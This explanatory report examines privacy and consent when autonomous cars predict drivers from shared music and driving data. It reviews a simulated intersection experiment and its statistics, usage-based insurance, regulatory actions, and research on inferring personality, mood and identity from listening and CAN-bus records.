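# Privacy and consent when autonomous systems predict people from their listening and driving data

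## What would people be asked to share, and what counts as consent?

To drive safely, an autonomous car has to predict what the people around it will do next. Most of the information for those predictions comes from the car's own sensors, but some could come from the people themselves. A modern car and the phone inside it can continuously record how the driver brakes, where they go and what they listen to. An autonomous system with real-time access to that record might predict the driver better, but the record can also expose things the driver would rather keep private.

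*Activity data* means records of what a person is doing, such as the music they play or how they brake. It doesn't include facts they state about themselves, such as their age on an insurance form. A *signal* is one piece of activity data that reaches an agent (a machine or program that acts on its own) while the agent is deciding how to act.

When a human driver and an autonomous car approach an intersection from different directions, one of them has to give way. The autonomous car can measure the other vehicle's position and speed, but it can't tell what music is playing inside unless someone sends it that information. Liebman and Stone (2023), in *Utilizing Mood-Inducing Background Music in Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated this situation and found that the autonomous car crossed faster when it knew what kind of music the person was hearing, with no sign of extra crashes. They imagine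 people signing up for services that share their driving information with autonomous vehicles, much as insurers' apps already collect it. They don't expect everyone to share their music in real time, but suggest that some people might, either for the benefits or because they already share so much on social media.

### Why a car has to predict people

An autonomous car that reacted only to what others had already done would be dangerous. Another vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres every second, so by the time it has plainly failed to slow for a junction, it may be too late for the autonomous car to brake. But if the car assumes the worst of everybody and waits until nobody could possibly cross its path, it may wait a very long time.

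Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, describes driving situations with hundreds of objects in them. Its software must account for how differently cyclists, cars and pedestrians move, and it predicts many possible paths for each. Human drivers also make such predictions, and Waymo (2026) has built a computer model of a careful and competent driver who keeps revising beliefs as a situation develops and brakes or swerves accordingly, despite uncertainty about other road users' intentions. Sensors can measure a vehicle's position and speed, but whether its driver is about to yield remains a guess, which private information about the driver could in principle improve.

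### Three ways to learn about a person

An autonomous car can observe a person from outside, receive a message that their vehicle broadcasts, or receive data from their accounts or devices.

Today's robotaxis work by watching the people around them. Waymo's vehicles carry radar, cameras (29 of them on its Jaguar cars) and lidar, which measures distance by bouncing laser pulses off objects. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes software that combines these inputs to predict other road users' behaviour, and reports a more than ten-fold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers. Any signal from inside somebody else's car would have to improve on a system that already predicts well with its own sensors. The crash figure doesn't show how much improvement is still possible, because it compares Waymo with human drivers, not with a Waymo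 car that had more information about them. The people in view of the cameras don't give consent, and there is no practical moment to ask them for it.

*How Safe Is Your Data in Connected and Autonomous Cars* (Chougule, Chamola and colleagues, 2026) describes "vehicle-to-vehicle" communication, in which vehicles broadcast their speed, location and direction to other vehicles by short-range radio or over the mobile network. Related systems exchange data with traffic lights and toll booths. The messages between vehicles mostly repeat what a camera would see, but they can also come from vehicles around a blind corner. Broadcasting weakens privacy because the messages have no single chosen recipient. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, left these systems out of its *Guidelines 01/2020 on processing personal data in the context of connected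 vehicles* (2021), citing among other things the "continuous broadcasting of personal data" and the unprecedented amounts of location data involved.

Accounts and devices can reveal more about a person, such as what is playing in the car now or how the same person drove last month. Spotify's *Scopes* lists the permissions that outside apps can request from users of the music service, including one to "Read your currently playing content". With the driver's approval, an app could already use this permission to identify the song in the intersection scene.

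Waymo's robotaxi passengers can also connect their Spotify accounts to the car, and Waymo remembers the account until they disconnect it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Waymo integrates Spotify into robotaxis across three US cities*. Waymo explains on its help page that the rider's music then starts automatically on each trip unless the rider turns that feature off. Passengers playing their own music is very different from a stranger's car reading a driver's playlist at a junction, but it shows how ordinary it has become to link a listening account to an autonomous car.

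### Telematics and usage-based insurance

Car insurers already offer millions of people a similar bargain. *Telematics* means collecting and transmitting data on how, when and where someone drives, and *usage-based insurance* is car insurance priced partly on that data. According to the NAIC's *Understanding Usage-Based Insurance*, a consumer guide from the association of US state insurance regulators, a device in the car or the driver's phone records things like miles driven, time of day, location, rapid acceleration, hard braking and hard cornering, and sends them to the insurer. Traditional insurers set prices using the customer's driving record, credit-based score, personal characteristics, type of vehicle and where they keep it. Usage-based insurance also takes into account how the customer actually drives. A person who mainly drives short distances at lower speeds will probably pay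 less than one who drives far and fast, and premiums can go up as well as down.

An insurer estimates the chance of a driver making a claim over the coming months, while an autonomous car has to predict what the driver will do in the next few seconds. Drivers who share their data also get a clearer benefit from insurance, since they may receive a discount. In Liebman and Stone's experiment, the improvement was in the autonomous car's crossing time.

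### What people hand over and what others infer

Suppose the driver at the intersection agrees to send the song. The autonomous car receives a title and an artist. To estimate whether this person will drive slowly, it has to make at least two inferences, from the song to a mood and from the mood to a way of driving. Liebman and Stone avoided the first inference by using songs that earlier research had already sorted into happy and sad. They point out that software could sort unfamiliar music.

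Driving data works the same way. A log records each hard stop, and a company may conclude from many of them that the driver is risky. That conclusion can be wrong. Chougule and colleagues warn that frequent hard braking may put someone in a high-risk class even when they were reacting sensibly to sudden changes in traffic. A person can therefore agree to share every item in the log without knowing what the company will infer about them.

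Regulators have begun to treat raw data and the conclusions drawn from it together. In January 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, finalized a settlement with General Motors over the sale of drivers' data. The FTC's *Decision and Order* defines protected driver data to include both information from the vehicle and data that algorithms derive from it. The definition covers radio listening as well as hard braking, seat belt use and late-night driving.

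### Who is involved

It is tempting to think of sharing as something between a driver and a machine. There are usually more parties than that.

| Party | At the intersection | In usage-based insurance |
|---|---|---|
| The person who shares | The driver with the music on | The policyholder |
| The agent that receives | The autonomous car | The insurer's pricing software |
| The company behind the agent | The car's maker or operator | The insurer |
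| Later buyers | Data firms, advertisers, insurers | Data firms, advertisers |
| People who never agreed | A passenger who chose the song | A relative who borrows the car |

The distinction between the agent and the company matters because the autonomous car uses the song only for the few seconds of the crossing, while the company may want to keep the data, combine it with other records or sell it. European law puts most of the duties on the "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data, and several companies can hold that role jointly.

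Later buyers of the data are the hardest for a driver to identify. In its *Complaint* against General Motors, the FTC alleged that the carmaker let a data company's licensees receive information about which radio station a driver had on. A driver who had agreed to something on a dealer's screen was then three companies away from whoever held the record.

Cars often collect data about people who never agreed to it. The European Data Protection Board notes that a company might inform only the vehicle's owner, who might not be the driver, and that consent is hard to get from drivers and passengers unconnected to the owner when the car is rented, borrowed or second-hand. Cameras and location records can also involve passers-by.

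### The vocabulary of consent

In an *opt-in* scheme, such as an insurer's app that records trips only after the driver installs it and accepts monitoring, people share nothing until they agree. In an *opt-out* scheme, they share data by default until they object. Some General Motors cars from model year 2019 onwards had a setting to mask their location, but according to the FTC it was off by default, so the company could keep collecting location data until the driver found the setting and switched it on.

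*Express consent* is agreement that a person gives by a clear, separate act after learning what a company collects and why. A driver would give it by tapping "yes" on a screen whose only question is whether the car may send the current song to nearby autonomous vehicles so that they can predict the car's movements. Accepting a long privacy policy to switch on the car's connected services would not be enough under the FTC's order, which requires the explanation to be separate from any such document. An opt-in scheme can still fall short of express consent, because people can tick a box without having learned what it is for.

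Other rules restrict the company even after the person has consented. *Purpose limitation* means that a company may not use data it collected for one purpose for an unrelated one. For example, the European Data Protection Board says a company may not share the technical data a vehicle transmits for maintenance with motor insurers to create driver profiles unless the user consents to that as well. *Data minimisation* means that a company should collect, keep and pass on no more data than it needs for its purpose. The Board notes that a company can use a gyroscope to detect that a car is moving, without collecting the car's location.

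A *use ban* is a law that forbids using certain data for a certain decision, whether or not the person agreed. *Telematics for Usage Based Insurance*, by the lawyer Ron Raether (2025), lists a complete ban on telematics data in underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms) among the approaches in recent US state bills. Under such a law, an insurer could not refuse to insure a driver because of a record of hard braking, even if the driver had volunteered it.

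These rules give very different weight to a person's agreement. Under purpose limitation, fresh consent can give an insurer access to the maintenance data. Minimisation can override consent, and in the Board's view a weather app should not be able to read a car's location every second "even with the consent of the data subject". A use ban applies whether or not the person consents. The argument for such a ban is that some people agree only because of a discount they can't afford to refuse, or a screen they didn't understand. The drawback is that a careful driver can't offer a clean record as proof.

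### What there is to gain and lose

Sharing driving data can benefit other people as well as the driver. A car that receives data from vehicles ahead can route around congestion, and one that has crashed can send its location and condition to the emergency services without anyone making a call. Better prediction at intersections would reduce waiting and perhaps collisions. In the Consumer Federation of America's *Letter to NAIC Property and Casualty Committee on Telematics* (2025), consumer representatives told regulators that, with proper oversight, insurance monitoring could match prices more accurately to risk, encourage safer driving and reduce insurers' reliance on unfair socioeconomic factors. If a driver refuses to share driving data, the insurer may judge them by their credit score instead.

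The same representatives had substantial concerns about accountability and transparency, and most of what drivers give up relates to those concerns. Location data alone can reveal where someone lives, works and worships. Drivers have little control over how their data is used once it has left the car, and the European Data Protection Board warns of "function creep", the gradual spread of data into uses that nobody mentioned at the start. A driver who joined for a discount might not have considered that the insurer could use the device's data to settle a claim after an accident. The NAIC advises drivers to ask, before signing up, whether they will get to decide if the insurer can do this.

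Liebman and Stone also worry that using background information in this way exposes people to subtle forms of manipulation, though they leave the discussion to others. If certain songs make people drive more slowly, a car could use that knowledge to predict how someone already listening to one will drive, but a company that chose the songs could also use it to influence how people drive.

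## Does knowing what a driver is listening to help an autonomous car?

Liebman and Stone's experiment suggests that knowing what a driver is listening to can help an autonomous car, at least in a simple simulation. But the autonomous car saved little time, and it had much less information about the other driver than a modern robotaxi could gather by observation.

### The experiment

Twenty-two graduate student volunteers each spent about half an hour at a screen, driving a simulated car towards an intersection while an autonomous car approached from a different direction. They could speed forward, brake or reverse. They had to reach the other side without a crash, and the researchers warned them that the other car might behave unpredictably. After each crossing, or trial, the screen showed how long both cars had taken.

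Each student practised for about three minutes and then completed 192 trials in 16 blocks of 12. A new song started with each block, and happy and sad blocks alternated. The songs came from the team's earlier work. *On the Impact of Music on Decision Making in Cooperative Tasks* (Liebman, White and Stone, 2018) describes eight publicly available songs. The happy ones were upbeat and in major keys, while the sad ones were slow, sombre and in minor keys. A separate group of 40 people had rated each song's mood on a seven-point scale, and their ratings matched the labels.

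For the first 96 trials, the autonomous car acted at random while its software learned from the results. It then drove 48 trials with a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that took the music into account, and 48 with a policy that ignored it. The order of the two policies varied between students, so practice and tiredness shouldn't have favoured either one.

### How the car learned

The software used reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher numerical reward. The reward for each trial was:

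reward = −(completion time) − 100 × (1 if the cars crashed, 0 if not)

A safe crossing that took 8 seconds would score −8, and a crash after 8 seconds would score −108. The car chose an action at the start, halfway to the intersection and on reaching it. Each time it could go fast, go slow or brake. If it stopped, it chose again after three to five seconds.

To choose well, the car needs an estimate of how each action will eventually turn out. A standard method called Q-learning gives every action *a* in every situation *s* a value, Q(s, a), and updates it after each experience:

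Q(s, a) = r + 0.9 × (the highest Q value available in the next situation)

Here *r* is the immediate reward, and the factor of 0.9 makes later rewards count slightly less. Over many updates, the penalty for a crash lowers the value of the earlier choices that led to it. There are too many combinations of position and speed to store in a table, so Liebman and Stone used a small neural network, with two layers of 32 units, to estimate the value of each of the three actions from a list of numbers describing the situation.

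Ninety-six trials is very little data for this kind of learning. To learn more from them, the software stored every trial. After each new one, it drew 20 stored trials at random and trained on them 100 times. It also credited each trial's final reward directly to the decisions made earlier in that trial.

The music-unaware network received eight numbers: the positions of the two cars, their speeds, the time elapsed, and three yes-or-no entries for whether each car had finished and whether they had crashed. The music-aware network received a ninth, which was 1 or 0 depending on whether the song was happy or sad. Both networks learned from the same trials, so the ninth number was the only difference between them.

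### What the car gained

Both learned policies beat random driving, and the car finished faster on average with the music-aware policy than with the music-unaware one. The improvement was much greater under sad music. People tended to drive more slowly to sad songs, and the music-aware car responded by choosing "fast" more often and "slow" much less often. It also braked more at the intersection, which Liebman and Stone explain as a side effect of driving faster overall. The two policies' responses to happy and sad music differed significantly only at this last decision point, after the car had observed the other driver's approach speed.

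Crash rates didn't differ significantly, and if anything the music-aware policy seemed to crash less. But an experiment of this size could miss an increase of one crash in every hundred crossings. The car's own reward penalizes that as much as adding a second to every crossing, which could easily outweigh a small saving in time. The completion times can't show whether this happened because they leave out the trials that ended in a crash.

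Those times are also only for the autonomous car. Liebman and Stone chose them as an easily interpreted measure of how well the car itself did, and they don't report whether the students crossed any sooner when the car knew their music. The car might have saved time by going first more often and making the students wait, so the result doesn't show who gains or loses when a driver becomes more predictable.

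### How strong is the statistical evidence?

The effect size was 0.13, meaning that the average crossing times under the two policies differed by 13% of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much the times vary from one crossing to another. If the standard deviation were two seconds, for example, the car would cross about a quarter of a second faster on average with the music-aware policy. If crossing times follow a bell curve, a random crossing under that policy would be faster than a random crossing under the other about 54% of the time.

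Detecting such a small effect takes a lot of data. Liebman and Stone's power analysis, which calculates how large a sample a study needs, gave a figure of 19 to 20 participants. They don't show their working, but the standard formula reproduces the figure. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.13, a comparison of two groups needs about 930 observations in each. Each student supplied 48 trials per policy, so 930 observations per policy would require just over 19 students.

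The calculation therefore wrongly treats 48 trials with one student as 48 independent observations. All of them involve the same driver, who may be unusually cautious or impatient, and the same pair of networks, trained during that student's session. If one network happened to learn badly, it would drive badly in all 48 of its trials.

A safer analysis would average each student's trials under each policy and then test the 22 differences. If the effect size were still 0.13, the study would need about 465 people. That number is probably too high, because averaging removes much of the random variation between trials and so tends to increase the effect size. The number actually needed depends on how much the benefit varied from student to student, which Liebman and Stone don't report.

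The published p-value, far below 0.001, also seems too small for the effect size. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this big if the music had no effect. With 22 students there were at most 1,056 trials per policy, and an effect of 0.13 in a sample that large gives a p-value of about 0.003. That would still pass the usual threshold of 0.05, but it too assumes independent trials.

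Liebman and Stone checked whether a few unusual students were responsible for the result by repeating the analysis ten times, each with a random 16 of the 22 students. The result held each time, so it is unlikely to be a fluke caused by one or two people. The ten runs don't count as ten replications, though, because any two groups of 16 share at least ten students.

In an earlier account of the same experiment, *Sequential Decision Making in Artificial Musical Intelligence*, Liebman (2019) compared the students' own completion times under happy and sad music during the random phase. The difference was significant, and it became clearer after averaging each student's times. For the car's times, Liebman pooled the trials and treated the students as "draws from a stochastic environment". The evidence that these songs changed how people drove is therefore stronger than the evidence that the car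 benefited from knowing about them.

### Does music have a consistent effect on drivers?

Knowing the song helps the car only if it is reliable evidence about the driver. The team's earlier studies found that music had real effects, but the effects changed with the task. In *How Music Alters Decision Making* (Liebman, Stone and White, 2015), people judged whether words were positive or negative, and the music mainly shifted what they expected before they saw the word. *Impact of Music on Decision Making in Quantitative Tasks* (Liebman, Stone and White, 2016) covered gambling. According to Liebman's dissertation, which describes a version with 84 participants, people listening to happy music were more likely to accept good bets and reject bad ones, with no general shift towards taking or refusing bets.

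The results on driving were mixed as well. In the 2018 study, Liebman and colleagues analysed 18 students at a similar intersection, where the autonomous car always gave way if the student arrived first. The students drove faster to happy music and were somewhat more likely to enter the intersection first, though the second difference was only borderline significant. With sad music they drove more slowly but passed closer to the other car. An autonomous car with data showing that the driver is hearing a sad song should therefore predict a slower approach but a smaller safety margin. A university news item, UT Austin's *Transforming Human-Robot Interaction Through Mood Inducing Music* (2024), suggests that cheerful music might encourage risk and sombre music caution, a simpler pattern than the team found.

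Loudness may matter more than mood. In the same 2018 study, it had the strongest relationship with driving, and people got through the intersection faster when the song was louder. This finding is tentative because the study compared only eight songs. But drivers can turn any song up or down, so a car that receives only a title and an artist can't determine how loud the music is.

Research by other teams gives little support for a simple rule. Ghojazadeh, Farhoudi and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of music on driving performance and physiological and psychological indicators*, reviewed 19 studies with 987 participants and described the literature as scattered and contradictory. In the four studies that measured average speed, loud and medium-volume music had almost no effect compared with silence (0.01 and 0.02 standard deviations), while quiet music slowed people down considerably. Findings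 on tempo also conflict. *Effect of Music Tempo on Long-Distance Driving* describes an earlier simulator experiment in which 20 people drove faster and broke more traffic rules as the tempo rose, but Haghani (2025), in *Music can affect your driving*, cites a meta-analysis that found no overall effect of tempo for the average driver. Inexperienced drivers seem more sensitive.

In a study of general decision-making quoted in officeinsight's *Music and Decision-Making*, Santangelo and colleagues looked at more than 100,000 decisions and found that people decided faster but less accurately when music was playing. That suggests a car might learn something just from whether any music is on.

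On real roads, a driver's phone use may matter more than the choice of music. Patel, Worsham and colleagues (2026), in *Smartphones, Online Music Streaming, and Traffic Fatalities*, found that on the release days of major albums, streaming rose by nearly 40% and US traffic deaths by nearly 15%. They attribute the increase in deaths to drivers distracted by their phones. Gaurav Sood reanalysed the data, and *Did Taylor Swift kill a bunch of people?* quotes his results. Deaths were higher on those days, but albums with more streams didn't have larger effects, and the pattern disappeared for seven major albums from 2023 and 2024. Building a prediction system on this finding would be unwise. If Patel and colleagues are right, the useful signal would be that the driver is handling a phone, whatever the mood of the album.

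### Songs that people choose for themselves

In the experiment, the researchers chose the songs, but drivers on the road usually choose their own. Someone might play a sad song because they already feel low, so the song could reveal more about them than it did in the laboratory. Or they might play something cheerful to lift their mood, and the car would draw the wrong conclusion. Haghani reports that music people choose tends to distract them less than music chosen for them. The effect that the autonomous car exploited could therefore be weaker in ordinary driving.

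People also react differently to the same kind of music. In the Ford study *Intelligent Music Selection to Influence Driver Behaviour*, MacNeille, Theisen and Gusikhin (2011) put 39 employees in a simulator without a working speedometer and played them their favourite and least favourite genres. Seven drove faster to their favourite genre, and six drove faster to the one they liked least. As the tempo rose, five people sped up and four slowed down. The researchers concluded that the response "appears to be very personal". *Effect of Music Listening on Physiological Condition, Mental Workload, and Driving Performance* also found that the effect of rock and light music depended on the driver's temperament.

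A single label of "happy" or "sad" reveals fairly little about a driver, but it is also of little use to the car if the same label predicts faster driving in one person and slower driving in another. To interpret the song properly, the car would need a history of how each person drives to different kinds of music, a far more intimate record than the one bit the experiment used.

Liebman and Stone compare opt-in music sharing to driving safety apps "mandated by many insurance companies", which is odd because the music sharing would be voluntary. Volunteers might also differ from the students in the experiment, for instance by being younger or more attached to music, and a policy trained on their data might predict them better than it predicts everyone else.

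Their brief warning about manipulation is relevant to the Ford study, in which MacNeille and colleagues hoped to build a car that would choose music to have "a subtle influence on the driver's behaviour". They also mention an Apple patent filing on controlling the speed of music to affect a person's mood and behaviour during exercise. A car that influenced its driver through music could make driving safer by calming an aggressive driver or keeping a tired one alert.

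### What is a signal worth?

A signal is useful to the car only when it changes what the car does. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose half of all drivers are sad and half are happy. Sad drivers yield with probability 0.8 and happy drivers with probability 0.4. The autonomous car can go or wait. If it goes and the driver yields, it gains 3 seconds. If it goes and the driver doesn't yield, it loses 5 seconds stopping and sorting out the confusion. If it waits, it neither gains nor loses time.

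If the car doesn't know the driver's mood, the chance that the driver yields is 0.6, the average of 0.8 and 0.4. Going would then lose 0.2 seconds on average (0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.2), so the car should wait. The table shows the same calculation for each thing the car might know.

| What the car knows | Chance that the driver yields | Average result of going | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about mood | 0.60 | −0.20 seconds | Wait |
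| The driver is sad | 0.80 | +1.40 seconds | Go |
| The driver is happy | 0.40 | −1.80 seconds | Wait |
| The driver approached slowly | 0.76 | +1.08 seconds | Go |
| The driver approached quickly | 0.44 | −1.48 seconds | Wait |

If the music reveals the driver's mood perfectly, the autonomous car goes when the driver is sad and waits when the driver is happy. It gains 1.40 seconds in half of its encounters and nothing in the rest, so it gains an average of 0.70 seconds per encounter.

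Now suppose the car has no access to the music but can see how fast the driver approaches, and that 90% of sad drivers approach slowly and 90% of happy drivers approach quickly. A slow driver is then sad with probability 0.9, and yields with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76. By going only when the driver is slow, the car gains an average of 0.54 seconds per encounter. Adding the music would raise this to 0.70, so the music adds only 0.16 seconds for this car, compared with 0.70 for a car that can't judge the driver's speed.

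Even 0.16 is a high estimate, because it assumes that the song always reveals the driver's mood. If the song matched the mood only 70% of the time, and its errors were independent of the errors in judging mood from speed, the driver would give up some privacy without changing any of the car's decisions. The car would still go when a slow driver played a happy song, because that driver would still probably be sad, and it would still wait for a fast driver with a sad song, who would probably be happy. The same calculation applies to privacy schemes that add noise to the signal.

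A mood signal is more useful in low-speed encounters where a mistake causes a delay than in situations where a mistake could kill someone. In this example, the car should go whenever the chance of yielding is above 62.5%. If the penalty for a wrong guess were 100 seconds, as it was for a crash in the experiment, the threshold would rise to about 97%. Neither group of drivers is that likely to yield, so the car would always wait, whatever song was playing.

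### Prediction from how people drive

Liebman and Stone's car already knew the other car's current speed and position, so the music helped it beyond those basic observations. But it had no memory of how the other driver had behaved a minute earlier. Each song played for 12 trials in a row, so a car that remembered the last few crossings might have noticed, without knowing why, that the driver was going slowly. Comparing the music-aware car with one that had such a memory would be a much harder test of whether the music helps.

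Researchers have worked on this alternative for years. Wilko Schwarting and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a car estimate how selfish or altruistic other drivers were from their driving. They used *social value orientation*, a concept from social psychology that describes how much weight a person gives to other people's outcomes compared with their own. Their model treated a merge or a left turn across traffic as a game in which each driver responds to the other, and continually updated its estimate of each driver's orientation. Craig (2019), in *Self-driving cars and human emotions*, quotes the team's main result, that including the orientation reduced prediction error by 25% on 92 merges by human drivers.

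That figure isn't directly comparable with the effect of 0.13, since one measures errors in predicted movement and the other measures time saved. But the MIT approach is practical because no driver has to send anything and the car can apply it to everyone in view. It also raises a privacy problem, since a stranger's car estimates a person's character from a few seconds of driving without permission. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that psychologists can also measure the same trait with a questionnaire, but that would require the driver's cooperation.

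*SocialTraj* (2025) later built on this idea by estimating each vehicle's orientation from its past interactions and feeding the result into a modern prediction model. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) objects that a single scale from selfish to altruistic does not distinguish a selfish driver, who cares only about their own safety, from a reckless one, who cares about nobody's. Those two drivers could respond very differently to a car that pulls out in front of them. The music experiment simplified even further, since it reduced a person's whole state to happy or sad.

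Two surveys, *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) and *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025), describe the standard inputs to prediction systems as the recent movements of surrounding road users and information such as maps and traffic signals. Most systems do not use personality or mood. Knowing what a driver is listening to would help only if it improved predictions beyond what the standard inputs allow.

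### Data from inside the car

Recent studies have added information about the driver to these standard inputs, though they use signals much more closely related to driving than music is. Zhang, Ergan and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Road Construction Zones*, recorded 33 people driving past roadworks in a simulator. Their model predicts the car's path over the next five seconds from two seconds of data on the driver's gaze, steering, acceleration and braking, plus the positions of lanes, workers and other vehicles. It proposes six possible paths. The average error of the closest one was 1.09 metres, about 7% lower than the best competing model, and the error at the end of the path was about 13% lower. These improvements come from the model as a whole, so they don't show how much the gaze data contributed.

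In *TriDrive*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 197 hours of ordinary driving by 162 drivers. They combined a cabin camera's view of the driver's head and hands with vehicle data and video of the road. When driver-assistance features were on, linking the driver and road information to the vehicle forecast gave a gain of 0.084, on a scale from 0 to 1, in predicting when steering would begin. Adding detailed measurements of the road, such as the lane and the vehicle ahead, gave a larger gain of 0.286 in predicting a sudden drop in the time left before a collision.

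Both systems predict the movements of the driver's own car, so the sensitive data could in principle stay there. The intersection scheme, however, needs the data to reach another vehicle. A car might get around this by sending only a prediction, such as "about to turn left", without sharing data on the driver's gaze, hands and music.

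## What else do listening and driving data reveal about a person?

A car that sends only the prediction "about to turn left" reveals far less about its driver than one that sends the song, pedal movements and steering behind that prediction. Companies can use such records to guess things the driver never mentioned, such as personality and home address. Researchers can often work out a car's route without GPS, but their predictions of personality and mental health from music are usually only a little better than chance.

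### How a playlist becomes a profile

Many Spotify users leave their playlists open to the public. *From Beats to Breaches* (Cecconello, Conti and colleagues, 2026) tests what an attacker could infer about a person from these playlists alone. The researchers turned each playlist into 111 numbers, such as the average tempo of its songs, its mix of genres and the popularity of its artists. They trained a model on people whose age, habits and personality they already knew, then used it to predict these traits for other people and checked the predictions against the truth. An attacker using this method needs only the playlists of the people being targeted, because the model has already learned from others how music relates to these traits.

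The data covered 739 users and more than 10,000 playlists. The models' scores were modest, although Cecconello and colleagues call the threat "alarmingly accurate". The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model guesses wrongly or misses people it should have identified. The best models scored 0.61 for smoking, 0.59 for drinking alcohol, 0.44 for neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood) and 0.18 for country.

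Cecconello and colleagues' comparison with random guessing makes their results look better than they are. For openness to new experiences, their best model scored 0.35 and the "random" one 0.04. But if the data sorted people into three equally common groups, random guesses would score about 0.33. A score of 0.04 is more like what a program would get by giving everybody the same rare answer. The researchers also list sexual orientation, political preference and mental health among the things an attacker might want to know, but they didn't test whether playlists reveal any of them.

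### Personality, intelligence and mental health

Psychologists have studied the link between music and personality for decades. In 2018, *Musical Preferences Predict Personality* reported two online studies with about 22,000 people each. The first predicted personality, most notably openness and extraversion, from people's reactions to unfamiliar excerpts, and the second predicted it from the musicians they had "liked" on Facebook. In *Just the Way You Are*, Anderson, Gil and colleagues later analysed 17.6 million songs that 5,808 Spotify users streamed over three months. They described the accuracy of their personality predictions as moderate to high.

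A smaller study with very detailed data had weaker results. For a doctoral thesis in Munich, the psychologist Larissa Sust used an app that recorded every song 330 people played on their phones, for 43 days on average. She described each person with 844 numbers, covering melodies, lyrics and habits such as how many songs they played a day. A model using these numbers predicted openness with a correlation of 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Its squared error was only about 6% lower than that of predicting the average for everybody. It couldn't predict emotional stability at all.

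Intelligence is even harder to predict. *Deep Beats, Deep Thoughts?* (Sust, Bergmann and colleagues, 2026) compared five months of listening with scores on a 20-question reasoning test for 185 people. The correlation was 0.10, and the model predicted scores barely better than guessing the average. The lyrics were more informative than the sound of the music.

Revealing depression would be much more sensitive. Two studies examined 541 users of Last.fm, a site that logs what people listen to. *Tag2Risk* (Surana, Goyal and colleagues, 2020) found that people at risk of depression played more music that other users had tagged with words for sadness. *Static and Dynamic Measures of Active Music Listening* (2020) found that they also listened more repetitively. These differences between groups can be real even if most people who play sad songs on repeat are well.

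In *How much can music listening habits tell us about mental health?*, Li and Ren (2026) surveyed 736 people online about their listening, asked them to rate their own depression from 0 to 10, and tried to predict each person's rating. Guessing the average for everybody gave a typical error of 3.03 points, and the best model reduced it to 2.91. Age was one of the strongest predictors, so even this small improvement didn't come entirely from music. Li and Ren conclude that musical preference is "not a usable individual-level marker of psychological state". A full streaming log might give better predictions than these survey answers.

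A useless model can appear accurate. The best model for predicting whether people felt that music improved their mental health was right 74.7% of the time. But 74.5% of people had said yes, so a program that always answered "yes" would have done almost as well.

The table converts these results into a common measure, the chance that a model would correctly pick which of two random people scores higher on a trait. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The conversion assumes scores follow a bell curve.

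| Trait | Study | People | Correlation | Chance of picking correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Sust | 330 | 0.25 | 58% |
| Conscientiousness | Sust | 330 | 0.13 | 54% |
| Emotional stability | Sust | 330 | −0.06 | No better than a coin toss |
| Intelligence | Sust and colleagues | 185 | 0.10 | 53% |
| Self-rated depression | Li and Ren | 736 | About 0.26 | 58% |
| Self-rated anxiety | Li and Ren | 736 | About 0.18 | 56% |

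An employer or insurer who relied on such a model would harm many people by misjudging them, and those people might never learn why they got a worse offer. An advertiser has less reason to care about individual mistakes. If a weak prediction raised the share of people who respond to an advertisement from 5% to 5.5%, showing it to a million people would bring in 5,000 more responses.

### Does a song reveal the driver's mood?

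The intersection experiment depended on mood, which changes from hour to hour. In a second study for the thesis, Sust asked people about their mood around the time they were listening and compared their answers with the songs they had chosen. The links were weak, and weaker than in earlier research based on questionnaires or laboratory sessions. Sust suggests that the situation, such as what the person is doing, may matter more than mood.

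Jones, Di Cara and colleagues are more optimistic in *Mood Music* (2025). They collected 7,520 mood reports from 171 students, 163 of whom also supplied their Spotify histories, and concluded that the histories are a useful source of real-time information about mood. They hope changes in listening could reveal low mood early enough for someone to offer help. Their published summary doesn't give the size of the effect, so it can't settle the disagreement.

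If Sust is right, a sad song that a car receives from a stranger reveals little about how that stranger feels. That would be good for privacy, but it would also remove much of the reason for sending the song.

### Who is driving?

Driving data reveals more than listening data. Modern cars have an internal network, the CAN bus, that carries messages about speed, steering, pedals and engine many times a second. A device plugged into the car's diagnostic port can read these messages. Each person brakes, accelerates and turns slightly differently, and a model can learn those habits just as it learns musical taste.

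*A Critical Roadmap to Driver Authentication via CAN Bus* (Kidmose, Kidmose and Zou, 2025) reviews a decade of research on identifying people by how they drive. In a landmark 2016 experiment, Enev and colleagues had 15 people drive the same car around a parking lot and then along a fixed 50-mile loop near Seattle. Using 16 measurements, including brake position and steering angle, their software told the drivers apart with 100% accuracy. In 2021, another team needed only ten seconds of driving to distinguish three "authorised" drivers from 16 others with 99.7% accuracy. They also found that men's speed and acceleration fluctuated more than women's, so the same data gives some indication of a driver's sex.

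Kidmose and colleagues criticise the available datasets for problems including artificial fixed routes, infrequent measurements and too little variety in the cars. Software trained on one part of a trip and tested on another part of the same trip may be recognising that trip's traffic as well as the driver. Results are weaker in some harder tests. For example, one team tried to tell pairs of drivers apart using four signals extracted from a car's raw messages, with an average precision of 77%. Kidmose and colleagues published data from 16 people in four cars, including their everyday driving, to make more realistic tests possible.

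These experiments also don't show that anyone could find a stranger among millions of drivers. Software that wrongly matched 0.3% of people would produce about 3,000 false matches in a city with a million drivers. But in a family car, the software might only need to tell two or three regular drivers apart. An insurer could then learn that a teenage son drove on Friday night, even though only his mother had signed up for monitoring.

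Recognising people by their driving also has benefits. A car that recognises its owner's driving could detect a thief who has copied the key, and Kidmose and colleagues tested a prototype on the road. They also suggest using driving data to detect impaired driving.

### Where did the car go?

Some insurance schemes leave out GPS data to protect their customers' privacy. *Elastic Pathing* (2014) showed that this protects customers less than insurers claimed, because a record of speed and a starting point can be enough to reconstruct a route.

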